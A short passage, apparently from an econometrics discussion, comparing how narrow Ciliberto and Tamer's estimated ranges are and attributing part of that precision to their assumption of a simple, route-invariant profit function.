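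Ciliberto and Tamer's ranges are much narrower relative to the effects they measure. The data and models differ, but part of that precision probably comes from assuming a simple profit function that is the same on every route. They list the assumed shape of the profit function and the distribution of the shocks among the main limitations of their method.
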